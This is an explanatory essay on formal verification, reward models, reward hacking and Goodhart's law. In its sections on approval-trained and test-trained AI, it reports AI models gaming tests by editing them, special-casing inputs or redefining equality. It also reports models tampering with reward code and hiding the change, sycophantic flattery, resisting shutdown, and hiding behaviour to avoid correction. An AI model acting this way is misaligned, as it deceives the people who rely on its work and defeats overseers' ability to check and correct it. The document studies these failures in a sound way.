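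Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations from the version with all three tools and agreed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27 per cent of its compiling translations did not state the original theorem. One of them was meant to state that a set of matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its "inverse" as zero, much as `Nat` defines 20 − 50 as 0. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

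The newer models did far better than the table indicates. A further review found errors in only one of GPT-6 Astra's 25 rejected translations and three of Opus 5.5's 29. In most of the other cases, the judge, GPT-5.2, had rejected good translations that were written in an unusual way.

We should expect this when a system improves but its judge does not. Suppose the judge accepts 10 per cent of bad translations and rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so about 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only ten are bad, it rejects nine of those and 99 good ones, so only about 8 per cent of its rejections are correct.

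It is still unclear how many errors the newest models make, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have been trained on them. Textbook theorems are also much easier to translate than a new result or a description of a hospital's software.

Translation also seems less reliable when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to help them find mistakes. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2 per cent of the correct steps but almost 19 per cent of the incorrect ones. Often, a student had made a small error that stopped the Lean code compiling, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system quietly fixed it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find flaws in a design by having AI translate it.

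### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal proof has also made some software much more reliable. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system *kernel* (unrelated to Lean's kernel). A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do with the computer's memory and devices, so a bug in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues used a proof checker called Isabelle for the main proof, which they announced in the 2009 paper *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*.

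"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" describes a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything its specification doesn't allow. The specification defines what the kernel should do in response to every request. The proof rules out classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. The verification work also exposed more than 140 bugs in the C code.

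Because the specification could itself be wrong, the team later proved that it had the security properties people wanted, including that a program cannot read or change data without permission to do so. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The proofs still rest on assumptions:

- The processor works as its manual describes.
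- A small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct, as is the code that starts the machine.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, trusted or held back by special hardware.

The proof about reading data covers what a program can learn from the contents of memory, but not from measuring how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which use such measurements to recover secrets from ordinary processors. Spectre did not contradict the seL4 proof, because the proof's model of the processor does not include the behaviour that Spectre exploits. The main proof also sets no limit on how long the kernel takes to respond, which matters in a car's brakes, so engineers have to work out the maximum response time separately for each processor.

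The proof still has practical value. In tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional attackers started with control of one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter running seL4 but could not reach the flight controls from there.

Bugs in verified systems are mostly outside the verified part. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the ordinary code that connected the verified part to the rest of the machine, and the others were in specifications and verification tools.

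In a more recent dispute, the two sides disagree about whether the bugs were in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs, which advertises formal verification. It also complains that one of the libraries had silently produced wrong results on some platforms in late 2025. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Symbolic Software rejects this, as the title of its article shows.

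A loose rule can also go unnoticed for years. Zcash is a digital currency that hides the amounts people send, and each transaction carries a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reports that from May 2022 one of these rules accepted false inputs, so an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. Leading cryptographers examined the system for four years without noticing the flaw, which the security engineer Taylor Hornby found in May 2026 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Josh Swihart, who runs a company that develops Zcash, said that the mistake was in the handwritten rules and that the cryptography and the program that makes the proofs were sound. Because Zcash transactions are private, nobody can prove from the records whether anyone used the flaw, although the developers think it unlikely.

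### The proposal for AI with safety guarantees

Some researchers want guarantees like seL4's for AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of such approaches. Each has a safety specification, a world model and a verifier.

For a delivery drone, the specification could be that it never comes within two metres of a person. The world model would describe the drone, the wind, the battery and how people move. The verifier would have to show that, if the world model is right, the chance of breaking the specification is below, say, one in a million per flight. If the verifier can't show this, the drone does not fly. The approach is attractive because nobody would have to understand or trust the AI that controls the drone.

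Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on systems with complete symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, software could not collect accurate enough data about the world to apply them. Specifying what to prove is just as hard. Two metres is a clear limit, but people who worry about advanced AI want to rule out *harm*, and nobody knows how to define harm so that it covers both a manipulative conversation and a new virus.

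Machines that synthesise DNA do not come with a proof that nobody can use them to make smallpox, and drones do not come with a proof that they can't crash. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs would be extremely valuable, so if they were remotely practical, we should already be able to name several.

This argument from absence was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Proofs were lacking partly because they took so much labour, which AI has greatly reduced. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen say that formalisation that used to take years can now take days. But faster proofs don't address the other half of Dickson's objection. Even if an AI can prove any true theorem about a model of the wind, somebody still needs to have a good model.

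In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that the framework left the problem unsolved and "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed that the transition would be very hard, but argued that AI will bring both much stronger attackers and much better proof tools, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide. He also said that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. The halting problem does not rule this out, because a company needs only one program that does the job and has a proof of safety.

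Another reply is that the guarantee can be a limit on probability. Engineers build bridges with imperfect models of steel and wind, so they make the bridge stronger than the model requires. A world model could include a similar margin for error. This is a good answer for a drone with one narrow task, but it is less reassuring for a powerful AI. Unlike steel or wind, such an AI chooses among millions of plans, and the plans that look best in the model will tend to include some that look good only because the model is wrong.

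Omohundro's reply is most convincing for digital systems, where the rules are complete or nearly so. An AI company could reasonably aim to prove that a model cannot escape the software that contains it, given certain assumptions about the hardware. Proving that the model will do no harm once people act on its advice would require a model of how those people behave, and nobody has proposed a convincing one.

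### When people check only the statement

If AI writes both the programs and the proofs, people's remaining job is to check the statements. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen argue for this. They think nobody should need to read the equations in a circuit again, because reviewing its Lean specification is much easier. Their example is a common method of checking digital signatures, which takes a few lines to state with ordinary whole numbers, though a fast circuit for it is extremely complex.

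Some mathematicians already work this way. When Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for another Erdős problem, number 367, he wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to a post reproduced in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. On a public Lean leaderboard, people likewise review each new problem, and comparator checks the solutions.

This division of labour is sensible, but checking a statement is harder than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers grade the mistranslated theorem about matrices, and they gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Across the disputed translations, any two reviewers agreed only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In one case most of them approved a statement that had become false because the translation dropped a condition, and a later check in Lean confirmed that it was false. These were short textbook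 theorems, whereas a specification for a hospital's or bank's software could run to thousands of lines.

Lean can help with this part too. The engineer with the insulin pump could try to prove in Lean that at least one dose meets both assumptions. That proof would fail, exposing the swapped limits within seconds. Whoever wrote the bank theorem could test it on a balance of $20 and a withdrawal of $50. Two people can also write the same specification separately and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of translations that their judge had graded differently, and proved nine pairs equivalent. Two people who share a misunderstanding will still write versions that agree, just as Erdős left the same hypothesis out of two papers.

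## AI trained on approval scores and passing tests

Reviewers of a Lean specification look for a gap between a statement and what its author meant. The same kind of gap appears when companies train AI models, because training needs a score for every answer and nobody can calculate how good an answer is. For conversation, companies mostly use a prediction of how much people would like the answer. For code and mathematics, they often use an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on a score changes the model itself, whereas the vending-machine agents had a profit goal only in their instructions.

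### Training on predicted approval

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things, gets a score (the *reward*) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. When the reward comes from human opinion, the usual procedure is:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They do this for many thousands of pairs.
2. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is about 73 per cent.
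3. The main model writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the main model slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The engineers repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The reward model scores answers because people cannot read millions of them. But it has learned only from people's comparisons of answers from an earlier version of the main model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the main model keeps changing during training and may find answers that score highly but that people don't prefer. Engineers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the main model moves away from its starting point.

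### Training on automatic checks

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The tests check that the function returns 5 for (3, 5) and 9 for (9, 2). The model writes eight programs, and a computer runs the tests on each. A program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

One common method then compares each program's score with the group's average. If three of the eight pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing program counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

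Running tests takes little compute, and confident comments in the code don't affect the result. But if the tests cover only the inputs (3, 5) and (9, 2), a program that returns 5 for the first, 9 for the second and zero for everything else also scores 1. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that if a check in mathematics covers only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented working scores as high as a valid derivation.

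### The case for measurable rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn much more from measurable results and less from human ratings. They object that raters judge an answer before anybody has tried it. An expert can say whether a cake recipe looks good, but it is more useful to know whether people enjoyed the cake. A model trained on experts' opinions also can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

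Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think other fields have plenty of signals that could serve the same purpose as the proof checker, such as profit, sales, exam results, likes and energy consumption.

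Silver and Sutton accept that an AI pursuing just one of these signals would not be much use as a general assistant. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For somebody who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. They argue that if an AI started making too many paperclips, people's distress would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice gaming, and they add that it does not guarantee success. Wells Fargo's experience with such revision is discouraging, because the bank added measures of quality and its staff gamed those too.

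The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a more general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check, whereas anybody can invent a diet in seconds and it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

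- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- A computer can check many at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks quality.
- It is possible to rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

He expects AI to improve much more at tasks that are easy to check than at others, and computer-checked mathematics has since developed roughly as he predicted. His evidence from benchmarks is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these were easy to check. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there is less evidence either way about progress on them.

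The fourth condition is also hard to confirm in advance. Passing the tests may be an excellent sign of quality in programs written by people trying to solve the problem, but it can be a much worse sign in programs from a model that has had a million attempts at finding whatever passes.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who specialises in reinforcement learning agents, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that such agents are probably coming, but thinks nobody knows how to give them a safe reward.

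His examples use Silver and Sutton's own reward signals. If the reward is the number of steps on a fitness tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is the score on a Spanish exam, an agent could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, a powerful enough agent could force the user to report being satisfied. He argues that letting a network choose among 100 such signals does not help if every combination it could choose rewards something dangerous.

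Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward when they see its effects. The main dispute is whether this will keep working. Byrnes agrees that it works today, when engineers train an agent, watch it do something silly, and fix the reward. He expects it to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because an agent that would lose reward by being corrected has a reason to hide what it is doing.

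Byrnes is talking about the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, which would get their motives mainly from the reward. He thinks current chatbots pick up mostly decent habits from people because they learn first by imitating human writing. He is almost certain that the reward-driven agents would only be pretending to be kind, which is a lot of confidence about a type of system that nobody has built. The paint shaker point is more modest and harder to answer, because Silver and Sutton do not name a signal that lacks a similar shortcut.

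In the discussion under the article, Byrnes was fairly relaxed about the models of the time. He thought that a minor fault in its training had made OpenAI's o3 dishonest, and that companies would correct this very soon because lying and cheating are about as easy to penalise as wrong answers in mathematics.

### How far a model can push a reward model

The founding experiment on this is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how an answer's true quality changes as a model pushes harder on an imperfect reward model. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a substitute:

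1. They took a large reward model that OpenAI had trained on real human choices, and treated its score as the true reward. They called it the "gold" model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and looked up the gold score of the resulting answers.

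The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. The first was *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, without further training. The second was reinforcement learning, as described above.

In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then usually fell. To describe the pattern, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's. They used d, the square root of a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each answer is before and after. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward R then followed these curves:

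- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the true reward gains at first, and β how quickly that gain wears off. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are not from the experiment, the best-of-n curve is d(1 − 0.2d). Its slope is 1 − 0.4d, so it peaks at d = 2.5.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
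| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Choosing the best of six answers gives most of the possible benefit. Beyond 1,400 answers, the chosen answer gets worse. At d = 5, or 200 billion answers, it is no better than one picked at random, although it has the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues tested up to n = 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, so the prediction that the benefit falls to zero is an extrapolation. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest, which is good evidence for the curve within the tested range.

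With reinforcement learning, the decline is slower relative to the peak. Under the formula, the return to zero comes at about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the starting model, compared with twice for sampling. But reinforcement learning can also move a model much further from its starting point than sampling can.

The researchers suggest answer length as an example of what goes wrong. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The optimised model then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments.

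Several other results bear on how to limit the damage:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked higher.
- More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 a reward model did little better than guessing.
- A language model with five times as many parameters gained less from optimisation, and its true reward peaked at about the same distance. They tried only two sizes.
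- The penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, what would happen if engineers collected fresh comparisons and trained a new reward model several times along the way. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds would add βd ln k to the true reward.

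The main limitation of Gao's experiment is that the "true" reward was also a model. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the ratings it was trained to predict, but people's ratings can also depart from what people want. In an earlier experiment with human raters, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Gao's experiment could not detect that kind of failure, because the "true" reward was correct by definition. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

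### What later work has changed

Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model and train the main model directly on people's comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic. An adjustment to stop models favouring long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The study used GPT-4's choices as the true reward, so it too lacks human judges.

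Many reward models now write a verdict with reasons instead of just giving a number, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes. Researchers also distinguish more carefully between how accurately a reward model judges a fixed set of answers and how good a model becomes after training on it. Gao's curves show why this distinction matters, since a reward model can be accurate about ordinary answers and still misjudge unusual ones once the main model starts writing them.

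Companies increasingly replace human judges with AI, particularly for agents whose work takes a long time to read. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, found that such judges can mistake fluent failures for successes, as when an agent politely confirms a booking that never went through. A judge with generic criteria passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts, while one whose criteria came from examples with known outcomes passed 11.5 per cent. The difference is only three attempts, so the better criteria are promising but unproven. The judge was also a small model, and stronger ones may be harder to fool.

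### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Gao's experiment left out mistakes in people's own ratings. Such mistakes seem to have caused trouble in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

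OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and helpfulness. Adding user ratings was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

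An extra training signal can change which answer a model learns to give, even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 9.0 to 7.8. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11.0.

The testing before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results, so it released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

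This is OpenAI's own early assessment of its mistake. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not report retraining it without the thumbs signal. User ratings very likely contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

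### Coding models that game their tests

Flattery can't raise a score on automatic tests, but a coding agent can often see the tests and sometimes edit them. When the evaluation group METR gave o3 tasks in which speed counted, the model tampered with the function that measured the time.

Programs that game their tests are usually difficult to count, because working programs pass too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tests that contradict the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that requires it to classify 7 as not prime. No correct program can pass, so any program that passes has gamed the test.

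The researchers altered tasks from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software with many files. In some versions they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the models to follow the written description, to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to modify the tests.

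GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, gamed the tests in 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks where one expected result had been altered and 54 per cent of those where tests contradicted each other. It did so in only 2.9 per cent of the short puzzles with one altered result. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although Anthropic's newer models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

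Models passed the tests in several ways:

- They edited the tests, which was the main method for Claude models.
- They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever it expected.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, and gave a different answer the second time.
- They changed what "equal" meant. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two contradictory expected values.

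The last of these is hard to see as an honest misunderstanding, but some of the others are less clear. A programmer who finds a test that disagrees with the description might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date, and Claude Opus 4.1 once defended a bad change as "backward compatibility". However, the instructions said which to follow when the two disagreed, so the models were at least disobeying instructions.

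The study also measured several ways to reduce gaming, with mixed results:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones, short puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 much less |
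| Hiding the tests | Nearly eliminated gaming, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Stopped models editing them, but not the other methods |

The option to stop probably works because it gives the model an alternative to failing. Without it, agents in the study had to keep going after each failed attempt, and letting them submit repeatedly raised the average rate of gaming from 33 to 38 per cent. Many companies set up their agents in a similar way.

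Another remedy is to have a second model look for gaming. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where a plausible excuse often led them to miss the gaming.

Impossible tasks are rarer in ordinary work than in this benchmark, so the 76 per cent figure does not measure how often GPT-5 cheats its users. ImpossibleBench also tested finished models without examining their training, so it cannot confirm the obvious explanation for their behaviour, which is that they were rewarded for passing tests.

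### Whether gaming spreads

A model that has learned to special-case a unit test may just have a bad programming habit. It would be more worrying if it had learned something broader, such as to satisfy its grader by whatever means work. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent research that the habit can spread to other behavior, including deception and attempts to evade oversight.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with political flattery. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on the earlier tasks therefore led the model to game a task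 it had never practised, though very rarely.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used a more direct method, training models on about a thousand examples of harmless gaming, such as stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader was known to count. GPT-4.1 then also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by trying to avoid being shut down. Both studies deliberately taught gaming, so neither shows how often it leads to wider misbehaviour in normal training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported such misbehaviour arising from reward hacking in the company's production training, which makes the effect harder to dismiss as a product of artificial experiments.

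One countermeasure is *inoculation prompting*, in which engineers tell the model during training that gaming the tests is allowed. The aim is for a model that games a test to be following instructions rather than practising disobedience. Engineers remove the permission after training. Researchers have found that the method can improve a model's later behaviour.

It may not remove the problem completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that after common fixes, a model can behave well in most tests but still show this kind of misbehaviour when something in the conversation resembles its training. A company that used such a fix would therefore need to test the model in settings that look like its training tasks as well as in ordinary conversation.

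### Rates reported in 2026

AI companies now publish some figures of their own in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic released one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives these results for tasks that the models could not complete honestly:

| Model and task | Gamed, no special instruction | Gamed, told not to |
|---|---|---|
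| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better on every measure. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, so the test may have had as few as 40 trials, in which case some of these gaps would be only three trials. Anthropic's tasks also differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these rates can't show how much models have improved since GPT-5. But a year after Byrnes expected a quick fix, a leading model still gamed a fifth of impossible coding tasks after being told not to.

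A stronger model is not necessarily better behaved. In June, Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. Compagna (2026) reports that the model cheated more than any earlier model on that benchmark, but also found four solutions that no earlier model had found. Its code passed the tests of whether the software worked in 59.8 per cent of tasks, but passed the security tests in only 19.0 per cent. A company that trained or judged a model on the first kind of test alone would greatly overestimate how well it fixes vulnerabilities.

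Models also sometimes go beyond what their users have authorised, which OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined to do than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's figures for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, are more encouraging. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. This fits Astra's clean record with the vending machine. However, the number of flags is also a proxy. It can fall because a model misbehaves less or because it misbehaves in ways the monitor misses, and the monitors in ImpossibleBench missed a third or more of the gaming in realistic software.

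## Why a useful measure fails when it is pushed

Sales quotas at Wells Fargo harmed customers and owners, while the four-hour limit in English emergency departments probably saved lives. Both targets were easy to measure, and staff gamed both. Several researchers have studied mathematically when pushing a proxy helps or harms. The outcome depends largely on how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes and on what the proxy leaves out.

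### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

- Noise. Every imperfect score is partly luck, so anyone who picks the top scorer also picks good luck. The models at the top of the Vending-Bench table were probably a little lucky, since each average covers only five or six runs.
- Extreme values. A relation that holds over the usual range can break down outside it. Reward models learn from ordinary answers and then misjudge the unusual ones that training turns up.
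- Mistaken causes. Two things may go together because something else causes both, as products per household and profit partly did at Wells Fargo. Raising one then does nothing for the other.
- Adversaries. People with aims of their own change the figure, as ambulance trusts did when they "corrected" their response times.

Noise and extreme values can cause trouble even when somebody only chooses among existing options. The causal problem arises when somebody intervenes. A company may use a wind map to choose a site for turbines, but if it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the map becomes inaccurate. The mechanisms often occur together. At Wells Fargo, for example, the staff who forged accounts were also adversaries.

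Not every target leads to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. Noise is often fairly harmless.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a company gives job applicants a test. Their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means that a typical applicant is roughly 10 points from the average. The score equals ability plus luck. Luck also has a standard deviation of 10 and has nothing to do with ability, and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If somebody scores m points above average, their expected ability above average is

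m × Var(ability) ÷ (Var(ability) + Var(luck))

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. Here that is 100 ÷ 200, so half of any high score is real. An applicant who scores 30 points above average is probably about 15 points better than average. With a better test, on which luck has a standard deviation of 5, the real share would be 80 per cent. With a standard deviation of 20, it would be only 20 per cent.

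If the company hires only the top scorer, it can push harder by testing more people.

| Applicants | Top score, points above average | Expected ability, points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 68.8 | 34.4 |

Testing a million people instead of a thousand costs a thousand times as much and adds about 11 points of ability. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that the top score grows roughly in line with √(2 ln N) when the number of applicants, N, is large. The share of that score that reflects real ability stays the same. The returns diminish, but testing more people never leaves the company worse off unless it counts the cost of the tests.

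The score becomes less informative among the finalists, because they all score highly and the small differences between them reveal little about who is better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls to zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, because the goal keeps rising anyway. The correlation weakens, as Goodhart originally remarked, but without the damage that Campbell and Kerr described.

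Majka and El-Mhamdi found the same when luck and ability are related, as long as both are normal and ability varies more than luck. On average, two such quantities are related by a straight line, so if ability rises with the score at all, it keeps rising however high the score gets. Explaining harm therefore requires assuming something more than ordinary noise. As the AI safety researcher John Wentworth writes in *Constructing Goodhart*, "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect."

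### When a few errors are enormous

One such assumption is that the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose a company generates many computer programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Each program's true quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the score is nearly always exactly right. But one program in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds a random number of points to its score, usually many thousands, regardless of quality.

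| Programs generated | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 50 |

With 100 programs, the search works almost perfectly. With 100,000, about ten trigger the bug in the scoring software, and one of those wins. The winner is no better than a program picked at random, although the software still scores 99.99 per cent of programs correctly.

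An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, insisting on ever higher scores eventually brings the goal back to its ordinary average. If the error's tail is thin enough, as in a normal distribution, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal rises without limit as the required score rises.

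The difference comes from how a very high score is most likely to arise. When errors are normally distributed, it most likely comes from an option that is both very good and very lucky, but when they are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an ordinary option with one enormous error. The outcome is then only as bad as not optimising at all, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure stays excellent, because the highest scores come mostly from exceptional quality.

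Heavy tails would also defeat the penalty that AI companies use to keep a model close to its starting point. If a model gives one answer in a million that scores ten million points, its average score rises by ten points. The other 999,999 answers stay the same, so the penalty barely increases. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average score with as small a penalty as you like.

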